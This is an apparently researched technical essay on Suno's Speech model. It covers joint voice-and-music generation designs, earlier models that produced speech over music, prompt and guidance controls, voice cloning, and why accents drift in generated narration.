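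Diffusion models can evidently produce clear words, though the usual complaint is that they have trouble matching words to the right moments. In the tests reported in *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the diffusion-based system DiffRhythm 2 got 11.9% of the lyrics' phonemes wrong, compared with 20.1% for YuE. Both *LeVo 2* and the earlier *LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) favor using a language model to plan the song and diffusion to turn the plan into detailed sound.

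### What song generators show

The best published evidence on these designs comes from songs. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that comparisons between music systems can't show which design choice caused an improvement, because the systems also differ in data, size and how they were tested. The most useful experiments change one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SongGen*, came closest to doing this for mixed and separate tokens. They trained versions of one model on the same collection of about 540,000 English song clips, around 2,000 hours in total, and tested them on 326 song descriptions with lyrics. Speech-recognition software measured the share of wrong phonemes, and listeners rated the songs:

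| Token arrangement | Wrong phonemes | Vocal quality | Harmony of voice and music | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 51.8% | 3.55 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Mixed, with extra vocal training | 40.6% | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Parallel, no delay | 48.4% | 3.36 | 2.98 | 3.19 |
| Parallel, voice delayed | 47.0% | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.40 |
| Interleaved, voice first | 41.8% | 3.98 | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Interleaved, music first | 39.5% | 4.15 | 3.82 | 3.95 |

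The software often misheard singing, so the true error rates were lower, but the differences between rows are still informative.

The model trained to predict only mixed tokens did badly on the words. Liu and colleagues explain that the accompaniment is usually louder and more regular than the voice, so the model learns it first, at the expense of the singing. They had the model predict vocal tokens as well during training, then dropped that task when generating songs. The finished model still produced only mixed tokens but roughly tied with the best interleaved version overall, so much of the weakness of mixed tokens in this test came from the training method.

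The mixed version also scored higher for harmony, 4.01 against 3.82, when the models received a three-second sample of a reference voice. Without the sample, the gap shrank to 3.87 against 3.83. The test without a sample is closer to Suno Speech as Brody presented it, since users describe the voice in words.

The order of the tracks mattered too. Every version that put the music first did better on harmony than its voice-first counterpart. A perfect model could reach the same joint distribution whether it generated the voice or the music first, but these models were well short of perfect.

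Yuan and colleagues also compared mixed and separate tokens, using two small models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The model with separate tokens reached a training loss about 0.4 lower, meaning it predicted its training tokens more accurately. This is weaker evidence than a listening test because the two models predicted different tokens, and a vocal track with long silences may just be easier to predict than a full mix.

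Yuan and colleagues also noticed that in folk songs, YuE sometimes added an instrumental solo, such as a harmonica passage, while the singer paused. This is close to the museum example. They didn't measure how often it happened, but it shows that a joint model can learn to fill a pause without explicit instructions.

LeVo uses both kinds of token. A large language model first predicts mixed tokens, which set the melody, rhythm and tempo. A smaller model then predicts separate vocal and accompaniment tokens in parallel, using the larger model's internal calculations. These include calculations for a few steps ahead, so the smaller model has some information about what comes next.

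Ten music professionals rated the results from 1 to 5. When Lei and colleagues removed the separate tokens, the phoneme error rate rose from 7.2% to 11.0% and the overall score fell from 3.42 to 3.25. The harmony score barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.84. The mixed tokens were apparently enough to keep the voice and music together, and the separate ones mainly made the words clearer.

The LeVo team also retrained SongGen's best interleaved design on their own data. It scored 3.44 for harmony on full-length songs, compared with 3.76 for LeVo without its additional training on listeners' preferences. The team attributes the lower score to the interleaved design's longer sequences, which would be less of a problem for a short spoken piece than for a four-minute song.

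LeVo 2 kept the design and increased the training data from 110,000 hours to about 500,000. Twenty professionals rated its songs from 1 to 10. Adding the stage with separate tokens raised the overall score from 5.37 to 5.48 and reduced phoneme errors from 9.2% to 8.6%. These gains are modest, and some could come from the extra training involved. In another test in the same paper, the model without that stage scored 4.89 with 22.4% phoneme errors, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.37 and 9.2% measured just before the team added it.

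Looking ahead mattered far more. Without it, LeVo 2 got 47.1% of phonemes wrong. A model that generates separate tracks needs information about what comes next.

Other 2026 systems do more planning before generating audio. *SketchSong* (2026) adds a rough sketch of the song before LeVo's mixed tokens, and later splits the mix into four tracks. YuE2 first writes a readable score with the melody, chords and tempo. It then predicts tokens for the whole song, instead of separate voice and accompaniment tokens as YuE did, and uses flow matching to produce the sound.

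In a test of YuE2, experts preferred the version planned with the score 49.3% of the time and the version without it 34.6%; the rest were ties. They also preferred YuE2 to a system with a separate language model and diffusion model. That is some evidence for using one network, but it is of limited use for judging TTS pipelines because the two-model system separated planning from sound production, not voice from music.

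For songs, mixed tokens seem good at coordinating voice and music, while separate tokens help with the words. The strongest designs combine elements of both or start with a shared plan.

### Why speech may be different

A singer and a band have to agree on key, chords and beat, and a small error can make the whole song sound wrong. A speaking voice has no key to match, so much of what the harmony ratings measured is irrelevant to narration. Narration mostly needs music that suits the mood, leaves room for the words and changes at sensible moments. A pipeline's lack of coordination should therefore do less damage to speech than to songs.

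Mixed tokens lost the most lyrics when the accompaniment was louder than the voice. In the museum's mix, the voice is 14 decibels louder than the piano, so far fewer words should be lost. The codec might instead lose detail in the quiet piano, which would probably bother listeners less. If so, mixed tokens may work better for speech than for songs.

People tolerate blurred lyrics in a song they like, but a bedtime story with one wrong sound in every twelve would be hard to enjoy. Speech also has no melody to fix the length of each syllable, so the model has more freedom over timing and can get it wrong in more ways. The song experiments don't test whether a joint model can time speech well.

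### What Shulman has said about Suno's models

In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview recorded before v6 came out, Shulman explained how Suno handles a request for a song. Language models write the lyrics, and the system expands a short description of the style into fuller instructions. Suno's audio models then produce sound from both.

Shulman said the audio models "don't know that there's vocals and instruments", because Suno models everything as sound. He argued that building in musical knowledge would limit them. A model restricted to the 12 notes of Western music could never produce any other notes, and one with a fixed list of instruments could never produce a new sound.

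He described the starting point as a waveform with 48,000 samples a second. But he said an early breakthrough was finding a way to compress audio very efficiently, so the models probably don't predict those samples one by one. He didn't say whether they use codec tokens or some other compressed form.

Suno also chose autoregression over diffusion. According to Shulman, the company wanted to make complete songs that told a story, even though competitors' short clips sounded crisper at the time. He described the models as fairly small and credited much of their improvement to research and data on users' preferences.

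*Is Suno AI Worth It?* (2026), an article on the website of the voice software company Voice.ai, says instead that Suno uses two diffusion-based networks, Bark for vocals and Chirp for instruments. Bark is a real Suno model, the one WavJourney used for speech, which may explain the confusion. But Shulman's account rules out a division between vocals and instruments, and he named diffusion as the method Suno decided against. A diffusion-based decoder could still turn the model's output into sound, as in LeVo, but the article doesn't describe that.

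The LeVo tests fit Shulman's account reasonably well. Raters gave Suno v5 a higher overall score than LeVo 2, 5.72 against 5.48, but Suno got more phonemes wrong, 12.4% against 8.6%. One might expect a model of the finished mix to produce good music with less accurate words. The result isn't strong evidence, though, since Lei and colleagues specifically trained LeVo 2 to reduce phoneme errors.

### Which designs fit Suno's wording

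An autoregressive model of the finished mix fits best, because it would be a single model with a single output, matching Brody's "one cohesive track", and would work the way Shulman says Suno's song models do. A fine-tuned song model would not need a special mechanism to place music around a voice, because songs already contain instrumental passages between sung lines.

A model with parallel or interleaved tokens would also fit the announcement, since it generates voice and music together, but it is harder to reconcile with Shulman's remark about vocals and instruments. Such a model could also produce the single audio file that users receive, as LeVo does when its decoder combines separate tokens into one mix.

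Diffusion over a compressed mix also fits the announcement, but it would be a change of direction for Suno. The change is possible, because Shulman's reason for avoiding diffusion was that Suno wanted full-length songs, and a pep talk or a short poem is less demanding. Suno would still have to handle the need to set a reading's length in advance.

The term "one model" is also loose. LeVo contains two language models, a diffusion model and a codec, yet Lei and colleagues call the whole system a song generation model. Suno could likewise call a similar combination one model. A network that generated the complete voice before the music might also count as one model, though "in one take" would not describe it well.

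A separate TTS system and music generator would be two models, even if the music generator received the finished voice, so they would not fit the singular word "model". The most likely design is therefore an autoregressive model of the mixed voice and music, adapted from Suno's song models. This is uncertain mainly because Shulman was talking about music, and Suno may have changed its methods for v6 or for Speech.

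## Whether Speech was the first model of its kind

When Suno called Speech the first model of its kind, researchers and companies had already spent more than three years building models that produce both voice and music. Suno could have meant that no earlier model had produced the two together, that none had done so on request, or that no earlier consumer product was built to do so. The evidence differs for each reading.

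### Songs and videos

Taken literally, the claim is false, because singing is also voice. Suno's song models already put a voice and instruments in one track, as do research systems such as YuE and LeVo. So does Lyria 3, a family of music models for which Google Cloud published a guide in April 2026. Brody presumably meant a speaking voice, and the release notes support this reading with the phrase "a speech and its soundtrack".

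Video generators come closer. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates dialogue and other sound along with the picture, and a user can ask for music in the same prompt. Without the picture, the result would be a short piece of speech with a score. Suno's wording covers only audio models, so Veo 3 doesn't contradict it, but it does make Speech look less novel.

### Bark and VibeVoice

The earliest counterexample is Bark, which Suno itself released on 20 April 2023. Suno's *Model Card* describes Bark as a series of three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The first turns text into semantic tokens, a rough outline of the sound. The second turns these into tokens from the first two codebooks of EnCodec, a neural codec from Facebook. The third adds tokens for finer detail.

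None of these steps is specific to speech. Bark converts text to sound without working out phonemes. According to its documentation (Suno, *Bark*, 2023), the model "in principle, doesn't see a difference between speech and music". Shulman later described Suno's song models in almost the same way.

Users could get music from Bark in a few ways. Typing musical notes around a line made the model more likely to sing it. Users could also type "[music]", which Suno listed among the non-speech sounds it had found Bark could make. They could also start from one of more than 100 voice presets, and Bark would try to keep any music in the preset as well as the voice. Suno didn't explain in its instructions whether the music tag puts music under the words or between them, and it gave no method for choosing a genre or mood.

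Bark was also unpredictable. It worked best with about 13 seconds of speech, sometimes turned ordinary text into music, and could depart from the script. Suno warned that the output might be anything from perfect speech to several people arguing at a baseball game, recorded with bad microphones. The documentation has no test scores for music. It is good evidence that one model could produce both speech and music in 2023, though there is little evidence in it that anyone could reliably get narration over piano music.

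Microsoft's VibeVoice is a clearer case of generating speech and music at the same time, although Microsoft didn't design it for music. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for long conversations such as podcasts, with up to four speakers and 90 minutes of audio. A language model reads the script and a sample of each speaker's voice. For each frame of sound, it passes its internal state to a small diffusion model, which generates that frame in ten steps. VibeVoice is therefore autoregressive from frame to frame and uses diffusion within each one.

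VibeVoice uses unusually long frames, with only 7.5 a second compared with 50 in the earlier example codec, so 90 minutes of audio takes 40,500 frames. The script adds roughly half as many text tokens, and the total just fits within the model's limit of 65,536 tokens.

Peng and colleagues state that VibeVoice handles only speech, not music or background noise. But The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* pointed out that some of Microsoft's own samples contain background music. Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, explains that the music appears spontaneously and that users can't directly control it. Music is more likely if the voice sample contains it, but it can also appear with a clean sample if the script contains a phrase like "Welcome to" or "Hello".

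These triggers make sense for a model that learned from podcasts, which often play theme music under the greeting. The model apparently learned from them which words and music go together. Microsoft left background sounds in the training data because the developers liked the idea of music playing at the right moment.

Peng and colleagues had 24 people rate eight long conversations, about an hour in total. The larger version of VibeVoice averaged 3.76 out of 5, slightly ahead of a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS at 3.66. Speech-recognition software got 1.3% of the VibeVoice model's words wrong. These results concern the speech, and the team did not measure how often music appeared or how well it fitted.

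Speech was not the first model to produce spoken voice and music together. VibeVoice did so more than a year earlier, though its users often got the music by accident.

### Models that take a request for music

*VoiceLDM* (Lee, Yeon and colleagues, 2023) came out five months after Bark and describes a diffusion model that gave the user much more control over the background. The model takes two prompts, one for the words and one for the surrounding sound, so a user could enter a sentence and ask for it to be spoken in a cathedral.

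VoiceLDM learned to follow descriptions without any human-written ones. Lee and colleagues used CLAP, a network that converts both text and audio into lists of 512 numbers and produces similar lists for a sound and its description. During training, VoiceLDM received the list for each recording. After training, a user could type a description instead, because CLAP would convert it into a similar list. Another model, Whisper, transcribed recordings that had no transcript.

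The user can also adjust how strongly each prompt affects the result. At every step, the system estimates the noise ε several times, with and without the description d and the script s, and combines the estimates:

ε̃ = ε(d, s) + w_d × [ε(d, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + w_s × [ε(∅, s) − ε(∅, ∅)]

∅ means a missing prompt. Each bracket isolates the effect of one prompt, and the weights w_d (description) and w_s (script) amplify those effects. With the description's weight fixed at 7, raising the script's weight from 5 to 9 reduced the share of wrong words from 17.7% to 12.7%. It also lowered the score for matching the description from 0.198 to 0.175, compared with 0.251 for real recordings, so users who wanted clearer words had to accept a less accurate background.

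With both weights at 7, the larger VoiceLDM model got 13.1% of words wrong, compared with 21.2% for real recordings. The reference transcripts for the real recordings came from one version of Whisper and the test used another, so the 21.2% only measures how often the two versions disagreed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the generated speech was clearer. In the more informative listener ratings, VoiceLDM scored 3.88 out of 5 for overall quality and 3.89 for matching the description, while the real recordings scored 4.27 and 4.30.

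VoiceLDM is a plausible but unproven early example of music on request. Its second prompt could presumably ask for music, since CLAP can process descriptions of any sound, but Lee and colleagues reported no separate results for speech over music, and their clips lasted only ten seconds. They also made some of the training data by adding randomly chosen background sound to clean speech, which couldn't teach the model to fit one to the other.

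Boson AI's Higgs Audio V2 was public by August 2025, when Microsoft's team included it in the VibeVoice tests. Boson AI has since renamed the model, and its model card, *Higgs TTS 2*, lists "simultaneous generation of speech and background music" among its abilities. Fourteen months after the VibeVoice tests, Suno claimed to be the first with a very similar ability.

Higgs is an autoregressive language model that predicts codec tokens. Its developers started with Llama 3.2, a text model with about 3 billion parameters, and added 2.2 billion more to handle audio. They trained it on 10 million hours of recordings. The codec uses 25 frames a second and was trained on speech, music and sound effects together, so the same tokens can represent a voice, a piano or both.

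A user could ask Higgs for music but apparently couldn't direct it much. *Examples*, a collection of sample commands for the model, has one, labeled experimental, for reading a sentence over background music, but none that sets the music's genre or volume. The online demo used a music tag in the script, and a description in *Fix example*, by zachzzc, warned users that they might need several attempts.

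Boson AI published scores only for speech. Higgs got 2.4% of words wrong on a standard test of short sentences and 5.9% wrong on Microsoft's test of long conversations, where listeners gave it 2.99 out of 5. Boson AI may have moved away from background music in its next model. LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026) presents that model as one for conversational voice agents, with controls for emotion, style, prosody and sound effects.

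The strongest evidence that Speech was not the first model of its kind comes from inclusionAI, a research group at the Chinese company Ant Group. Its *Ming-Omni-TTS* was online by March 2026 and includes ten samples of speech with music. Each starts with a script and a specification of the music. One specification is for energetic electronic dance music with synthesised brass, on the theme of sport. The script, in Chinese, is a hype speech that tells the listener to focus, keep up with the powerful rhythm and sprint for the finish line. Half a year later, Suno suggested hype speeches as one use for Speech.

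The specification includes the balance between voice and music. All ten samples set the voice 5 decibels above the music. That makes the music loud for a background track, and Torcoli and colleagues recommended a 10-unit gap for television. The model works somewhat like VibeVoice, with a language model passing information to a diffusion model. It processes several frames at once, so the language model takes only about three steps per second of sound.

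inclusionAI also claimed a first, for an autoregressive model that generates speech, ambient sound and music together in one channel. Bark and Higgs make that claim doubtful too. The accuracy figures that inclusionAI highlights are for dialects and emotions, so they don't show how well Ming-Omni-TTS matches music to a voice. Even so, the samples show a user asking for a particular kind of music under a particular script, and a single model producing both.

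Several more models followed before October. *Dasheng AudioGen*, from May 2026, has separate fields for the transcript, the speaker's style, the music, the sound effects and the room's acoustics. A language model can fill in the fields from a short description, which would be similar to typing an idea into Speech. Its developers also claim to be first, but only among models that aren't autoregressive. They credit an earlier autoregressive system, BagPiper, with generating mixed audio, although it relied on descriptions of about 500 words for a ten-second clip.

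*MiDashengLM-Gen* followed in August with another model for complete audio scenes. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) appeared in September, while Suno was still testing Speech with a small group. The report describes an autoregressive model that uses one set of codec tokens for speech, music and sound effects. Users can specify the order and timing of sounds in a scene, and the model can generate speech with its background and atmosphere.

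The claim that Speech was the first model to generate spoken voice and music together on request is also wrong. Higgs did this experimentally in 2025, and Ming-Omni-TTS offered direct control of the music by March 2026. Speech may still sound better than all of these models, and Suno may not have known about them.

### The first consumer product

Most of these models were released for researchers and developers. A parent who wants a bedtime story with music is unlikely to install Higgs and run it from a command line. Speech is a feature in a popular app, and Suno built it specifically for spoken audio with music. No earlier consumer product with that purpose has turned up.

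Eleven Music comes closest. ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, released this music generator in August 2025, according to Adbrand's *Eleven Music*. By that October, ElevenLabs' guide *Prompting Eleven Music* suggested the prompt "peaceful meditation with voiceover". Brody's examples for Speech also include meditations.

The current version of the guide, ElevenLabs' *Best practices*, also has a sample prompt for a mascara commercial with upbeat music and "voiceover only". The prompt includes the opening line of the script and an instruction to put the brand name at the end. Users can set a length, such as 60 seconds, and specify when the vocals should start.

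Eleven Music offered consumers narration with music more than a year before Speech. But it is mainly for songs and instrumental music, and most prompts produce lyrics unless the user asks for an instrumental. Narration is a secondary use, as it was with Suno's song models, where people used workarounds to get spoken passages. ElevenLabs refers to a single model but doesn't describe its design, so outsiders can't confirm that it generates the voice and music together. The same is true of Speech.

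The third reading therefore holds if "built for it" excludes music products that can also produce narration. It is a narrower claim than Suno's, because Brody called Speech the first audio model, not the first app or feature.

Speech might also be the first model to combine control over the music with a useful length. Bark generated about 13 seconds of audio, VoiceLDM and Dasheng AudioGen generated ten, and the Ming-Omni-TTS samples of speech with music are one or two sentences each. VibeVoice could generate 90 minutes, but its users couldn't choose the music. A model that could read a whole bedtime story over music of the user's choice would be an advance on these systems. However, Suno hasn't published a length limit for Speech, and Eleven Music may already have been able to do this.

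Press coverage doesn't add independent support for any version of the claim. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 calls Speech an industry first in the headline of *业界首个：AI音乐制作平台Suno推出Speech语音生成功能* (2026), but attributes the claim to Suno in the text. The article doesn't compare Speech with earlier models. It also describes Speech as the first closed-source model to generate a reading and original background music in one pass. Limiting the claim to closed-source models would exclude Bark, Higgs and Ming-Omni-TTS, but BagPiper was closed-source too, so even this narrower claim is uncertain.

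## How users direct the voice, the accent and the music

### Getting a song model to talk

Before Speech, anyone who wanted narration from Suno had to get a song model to speak instead of sing. In Custom mode, they could try pasting the script into the lyrics box and putting words such as "spoken word" or "conversational" in the style box. Tags in square brackets could change the delivery partway through. The *Suno Guide* lists "Spoken Word", "Whisper" and "Silence" among the tags for v5.5 and earlier models. A tag could also include a description after a colon, such as whispered vocals over acoustic guitar.

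These methods were unreliable. In *Make Suno AI Speak Not Sing*, Whittaker combined limits on the musical style with spoken-word formatting, but still warned that a request for narration alone wouldn't always work.

The likely cause is the training data, since people sing nearly all the words in recordings of songs. A model trained on these recordings will usually sing whatever text it receives as lyrics. The script's layout could make this worse. On older models, users added a "Chorus" label to request a catchy melody and fuller instruments, which don't suit narration. Without labels, the model inferred the structure from line breaks and content, and a poem in short rhyming lines looks like a lyric.

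Choosing Speech presumably tells the system to speak the text rather than sing it. Suno could implement this with a hidden instruction to a song model, or with a model trained mainly on spoken recordings. Either way, the user no longer has to use part of the description to prevent singing.

### What Speech asks for

According to Brody, the user types an idea or a finished text, then describes the voice and musical style. The *Suno Guide*, which cites Suno's help article on Speech, also mentions a control called Variety, for "stylistic variation between generations".

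Suno's song form has two modes. Simple mode has one box for a description, and Suno writes the lyrics. Custom mode, which Suno seems to call Advanced mode in a video about v6, has the separate boxes and more settings. Neither Brody's announcement nor the release notes mention modes for Speech, so the song form's settings are a poor guide to what a Speech user will find. Speech could easily have the same division, with ideas going into a Simple mode and scripts into an Advanced one.

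It is also unclear how users set the accent. Europa Press reported that users choose the voice, the style and even the accent, and credited this to Suno's announcement. Brody mentions accents only in his joke about British ones wandering off to Australia. The joke suggests that users can ask for a British accent, probably in the description of the voice, but we can't tell from it whether Speech has a menu of accents. Adobe's *Generate speech from text* lists accent, language, speed and pitch as separate settings in Firefly.

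The Variety control could also affect the accent. For songs on v6, the Variety slider rewrites the user's style description, and setting it to 0 keeps the description as typed. If the control works the same way in Speech, a high setting might replace "Irish" with something vaguer or drop it, so a low setting is a sensible start for users who care about the accent. However, the control is described less precisely for Speech and may vary the results in some other way.

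### One bedtime story, three requests

The following example is an illustration, not a test of Speech. Suppose a parent has written this 60-word story:

> Mila the hedgehog could not sleep. The moon was too bright, and the owl was too loud. So she carried her blanket to the old oak tree and curled up between its roots. The owl stopped singing. A cloud slid across the moon. "Goodnight," whispered the tree. Mila meant to answer, but by then she was already dreaming of blackberries.

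The parent could ignore this text and type only the idea:

> A bedtime story about a hedgehog who can't sleep until an oak tree helps her. An older Irish woman reads it slowly over quiet solo piano.

Some system then has to write the story. The hedgehog may have a different name, the owl may never appear, and the story may run to 40 words or 200. A second request could change the story as well as the reading. This suits a parent who wants something new every night, but not one whose child wants the plot to stay the same.

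With the finished script, the parent pastes in the 60 words and describes only the sound:

> Older Irish woman, warm and unhurried, close to the microphone. Quiet solo piano, slow and sparse.

The words should now stay the same from one request to the next, apart from mistakes. Much else can still vary, including which Irish accent the narrator has, how she performs the tree's whisper and whether the piano stops before the last sentence. The words alone take 30 seconds at 120 words a minute, and the model determines how much silence is added.

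The description also covers the narrator and the piano together. "Slow" is meant for the piano, but it may slow the narrator too, because a joint model can apply any word to the whole recording. In a pipeline, the voice and the music have separate prompts, so the producer can ask for a slow piano under a brisk narrator. Some joint models, such as Dasheng AudioGen, reduce the problem with separate fields for voice and music. Brody doesn't specify whether Speech has one description box or two.

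For a version without music, the parent could delete the sentence about the piano. That might not be enough, because Suno built Speech to put music under a voice, and the model may add some anyway. A clearer request would be:

> Older Irish woman, warm and unhurried, close to the microphone. Voice only, no background music.

Even this might fail, for reasons that depend on how a description affects the model.

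Adding more detail doesn't always give more control. The *Suno Guide* reports that four to seven descriptive terms worked best with v5.5 and earlier song models. Fewer terms left too much unspecified, and with more, the terms began to conflict. This is one user's experience with retired models, but it is a sensible starting point for Speech.

### How a description steers the model

A text encoder, usually a language model or part of one, turns the user's description into lists of numbers. The audio model receives these numbers at every step of generation, so "Irish" can make some vowels more likely and "solo piano" can make drums less likely.

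A description often has too little effect on the audio, because it leaves so much open that the model can make good predictions in training without fully using it. A common remedy is classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference the description makes.

It requires a small change to training. The developers hide the description from a random share of the examples, often about one in ten, so the same network also learns to make predictions without one. When generating audio, the system makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

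guided prediction = unconditioned + w × (conditioned − unconditioned)

The guidance weight w sets how strongly the description affects the result. At w = 0, the result is the unconditioned prediction, which ignores the description. At w = 1, it is the ordinary conditioned prediction, which uses the description. Above 1, the system moves the result past the conditioned prediction and further from the unconditioned one, so the description has a stronger effect.

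The old problem of getting a song model to talk makes a convenient example. Suppose that without a description, a model speaks a script 10% of the time and sings it 90% of the time. With "spoken word" in the description, it speaks 50% of the time. Guidance in autoregressive models usually works on logarithms of probabilities, so let the score be the natural logarithm of the odds of speech. The odds are 1 to 9 without the description, a score of about −2.2, and even with it, a score of 0. The guided score is then −2.2 + 2.2w:

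| Guidance weight w | Guided score | Chance of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 99% |

A weight of 2 raises a roughly even chance to a fairly high one without further training. A real system applies the formula to the scores of every possible next token or, in a diffusion model, to the estimate of the noise, rather than to a single decision between speech and singing.

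A large guidance weight w reduces variety. If most recordings labelled "bedtime story" have a soft female narrator and a music box, a large w makes nearly every bedtime story sound like that. A very large w can push the predictions outside the range of real recordings, and the sound may then become harsh or an accent may become a caricature. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because the model makes two predictions at each step.

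A single weight also applies to the whole description. If the piano is right but the accent is faint, raising w strengthens both. Developers can use separate weights, as VoiceLDM did for its script and its description, but then strengthening one input can weaken the other.

Suno hasn't disclosed whether Speech uses classifier-free guidance. Its song form has a Style Influence slider, which runs from loose to strong and sets how closely a song follows the style description. Moving the slider would feel to the user much like changing the guidance weight w. Variety on v6 changes the description itself and doesn't set how strongly the model follows it.

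### Described voices and saved voices

Even with strong guidance, "older Irish woman" fits many voices. If the parent likes Monday's narrator and enters the same description on Tuesday, a different woman may read the story. A longer description narrows the range, but ordinary language has no words for most of what makes a voice recognisable.

TTS tools usually avoid this by giving each voice a name. In a sample request from Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the voice is "Kore" and a separate field sets the style to "cheerful and friendly". A producer can change the style for each sentence while keeping the same speaker. A user can also clone a voice from a recording. According to Freepik's *Audio tools*, Freepik users can save up to 100 custom voices per account and use them in any of its audio tools, in more than 37 languages.

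A saved voice can keep its accent in new speech. For Bark, Suno noted that a German voice preset combined with an English script usually produced English with a German accent. This helps users who want a consistent accent but is less convenient when they want the same narrator to have a different one, such as Scottish.

Suno has a voice-cloning feature called Voices. According to Suno's *Voices*, the user starts with a recording of between 15 seconds and 4 minutes and picks the best 2 minutes. Unaccompanied recordings work best, but Suno can isolate the voice from music. The user then reads a phrase aloud, and Suno checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the recording. When making a song, the user selects the saved voice and sets the Audio Influence slider fairly high.

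It isn't clear whether Voices works with Speech. Suno's instructions for Voices cover only songs, but Suno wrote them before Speech existed, so they don't rule it out. Neither Brody's announcement nor Suno's release note for Speech mentions Voices. An August release note also mentions only songs, telling users to record a voice once and "use it on any song".

There is no obvious technical obstacle to using Voices with Speech. Users can speak instead of singing when they record a voice, and the verification step already compares a spoken phrase with a singing recording. A profile made only from singing might be a poor guide to how someone talks, because singers hold their vowels longer and often change their accent. Suno would also need to make Voices compatible with the model that runs Speech. In its instructions for songs, Suno tells users to check that they have selected a model that supports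 Voices.

Even if the features do work together, not everyone can use them. Voices is only for people aged 18 and over, and Suno doesn't offer it everywhere. Suno's pages also conflict on whether free users can try it. According to the August release note, they can, but the pricing table that the *Suno Guide* checked in November lists Voices as not included for them.

Users may have another way to keep a real voice, since Brody gives the example of voice notes with epic scores. If people at Suno uploaded the recordings and Speech added music, the original voices may have stayed in the result. But Brody's instructions cover only typing, so the testers may have typed out the words for a synthetic narrator to read.

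### Turning the music off

In a pipeline, users can turn the music off by leaving out its track. This is harder in a joint model. Suno's announcement and release notes present Speech as a voice with a soundtrack and don't mention an option to turn the music off.

The system could instruct the model to generate speech alone. This requires training on recordings of voices without music, labeled as such. The voice would be clean because there would be no music to remove, and the narrator could pause without having to fit the music. However, the model would generate a new performance, so a parent who liked a reading and asked for it again without the piano could get a different voice with different timing.

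A dedicated setting should work better than typing "no music". According to the *Suno Guide*, typing "no drums" in the style box of older song models was unreliable, and users got better results from a separate field for things to exclude. This is likely because descriptions of recordings seldom mention what is missing, so in training the word "drums" would nearly always have described recordings that had drums.

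Classifier-free guidance offers a way around this. The system can replace the unconditioned prediction with one for the unwanted sound:

guided prediction = with music + w × (voice alone − with music)

If w is above 1, each step moves towards a voice alone and away from music. A large weight has the same drawbacks as before and could also remove sounds that resemble music, such as a lullaby hummed by the narrator.

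Alternatively, Suno could generate the usual mix and remove the music afterwards with separation software. This keeps the same narrator and the same reading, which would suit someone who wants to put different music underneath. But the software only estimates the voice, so it may leave traces of piano or damage quiet consonants. The timing also stays the same, so if the narrator waited for a three-second bar of piano after "whispered the tree", the listener would now hear three seconds of silence.

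A model with separate voice and music tokens could decode only the voice tokens, without needing separation software. The voice would be clean, but its pauses would still be timed to the omitted piano.

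## Why accents drift and pauses run long

Suno has admitted two faults in Speech. In the launch announcement, Brody joked that British accents can "wander off to Australia and back" and that dramatic pauses may be "*very* dramatic". The announcement has no figures, so we can't tell how often either fault occurs.

There are almost no independent tests. Press outlets such as IT之家 report the two faults secondhand, without trying the product. Digimuziek's *Suno Speech* (2026), an article on a Dutch music site, links to a recording. Its writer, Hans, tried a Dutch text and called the result a disaster. But the page also contains a leftover note, apparently from an AI writing tool, which says that whoever drafted the article had not tried Speech and that a Dutch example would improve it. Hans may have added his test later, on that advice. Even so, his test is weak evidence because it is one recording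 in a language Suno hasn't said it supports, and it has no bearing on British accents or pauses.

Explanations for the drifting accents and long pauses therefore have to come from research on other systems. Most of that research covers ordinary text-to-speech software, which has much the same faults.

### How an accent can drift

Accent drift is an unrequested change of accent partway through a recording. Suppose the parent with the hedgehog story asks for a British narrator. That could mean an accent from Glasgow, Cardiff or London. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a study of how audio models respond to different accents, points out that accents lie on a continuous spectrum with fuzzy boundaries. The accents of southern England and Australia are fairly close on it, and speakers of both usually drop the r in "car". The model could also produce a voice somewhere between the two, and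 *Accent Vector* (2026) describes a way to blend two accents on purpose.

When a request doesn't specify an accent, the model fills the gap from its training data, where some accents are bound to be far more common than others. Other words in the request can also affect the choice. In *Accent drift and nasality changes in voice cloning across contextual prompts*, a user from the Chicago suburbs reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora changed their accent depending on the video's theme. "Gamer" and "hockey" videos moved it towards Wisconsin and Minnesota, while "military" and "gym" videos kept it. This is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if hockey talk in the training data often came with that accent. Musical style might have a similar effect in Speech, so that asking for a banjo makes the narrator sound slightly more American, but this is a guess.

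An autoregressive model generates each token based on the ones before it. In training, those earlier tokens come from a real person, whose accent rarely changes in the middle of a story, but in use they come from the model itself. If the model happens to give the word "day" a vowel that sounds more Australian than British, another Australian vowel becomes a little more likely. The description still favours a British accent at every step, which could explain why the accents in Brody's joke come back.

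A small risk adds up quickly over a recording. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shift each second, independent of what came before. (The 1% is invented, since nobody has published a rate for Speech.) The chance that a two-minute track stays steady throughout is:

0.99^120 ≈ 0.30

A ten-second clip would stay steady 90% of the time and a 30-second story 74% of the time. A fault that is easy to miss in a short demo could therefore spoil most two-minute tracks.

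The independence assumption is too simple because a shifted accent tends to persist. If the accent has a 1% chance of shifting each second and, once shifted, a 10% chance of returning, it will be wrong for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of a very long recording. If the chance of returning is only 1%, it will be wrong half the time. How strongly the description steers the voice back to the right accent may matter as much as how often the accent shifts.

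### The same fault in text-to-speech tools

Accents can drift even when no music is involved. ElevenLabs' help page *Why does my voice change accent or language?* warns TTS users that a voice may "drift between different accents" when it reads a language it isn't native to. Wondercraft's *Why does my voice change accent or sound different across my production?* gives similar advice for another audio tool and adds that voices tend to drift more over long single lines.

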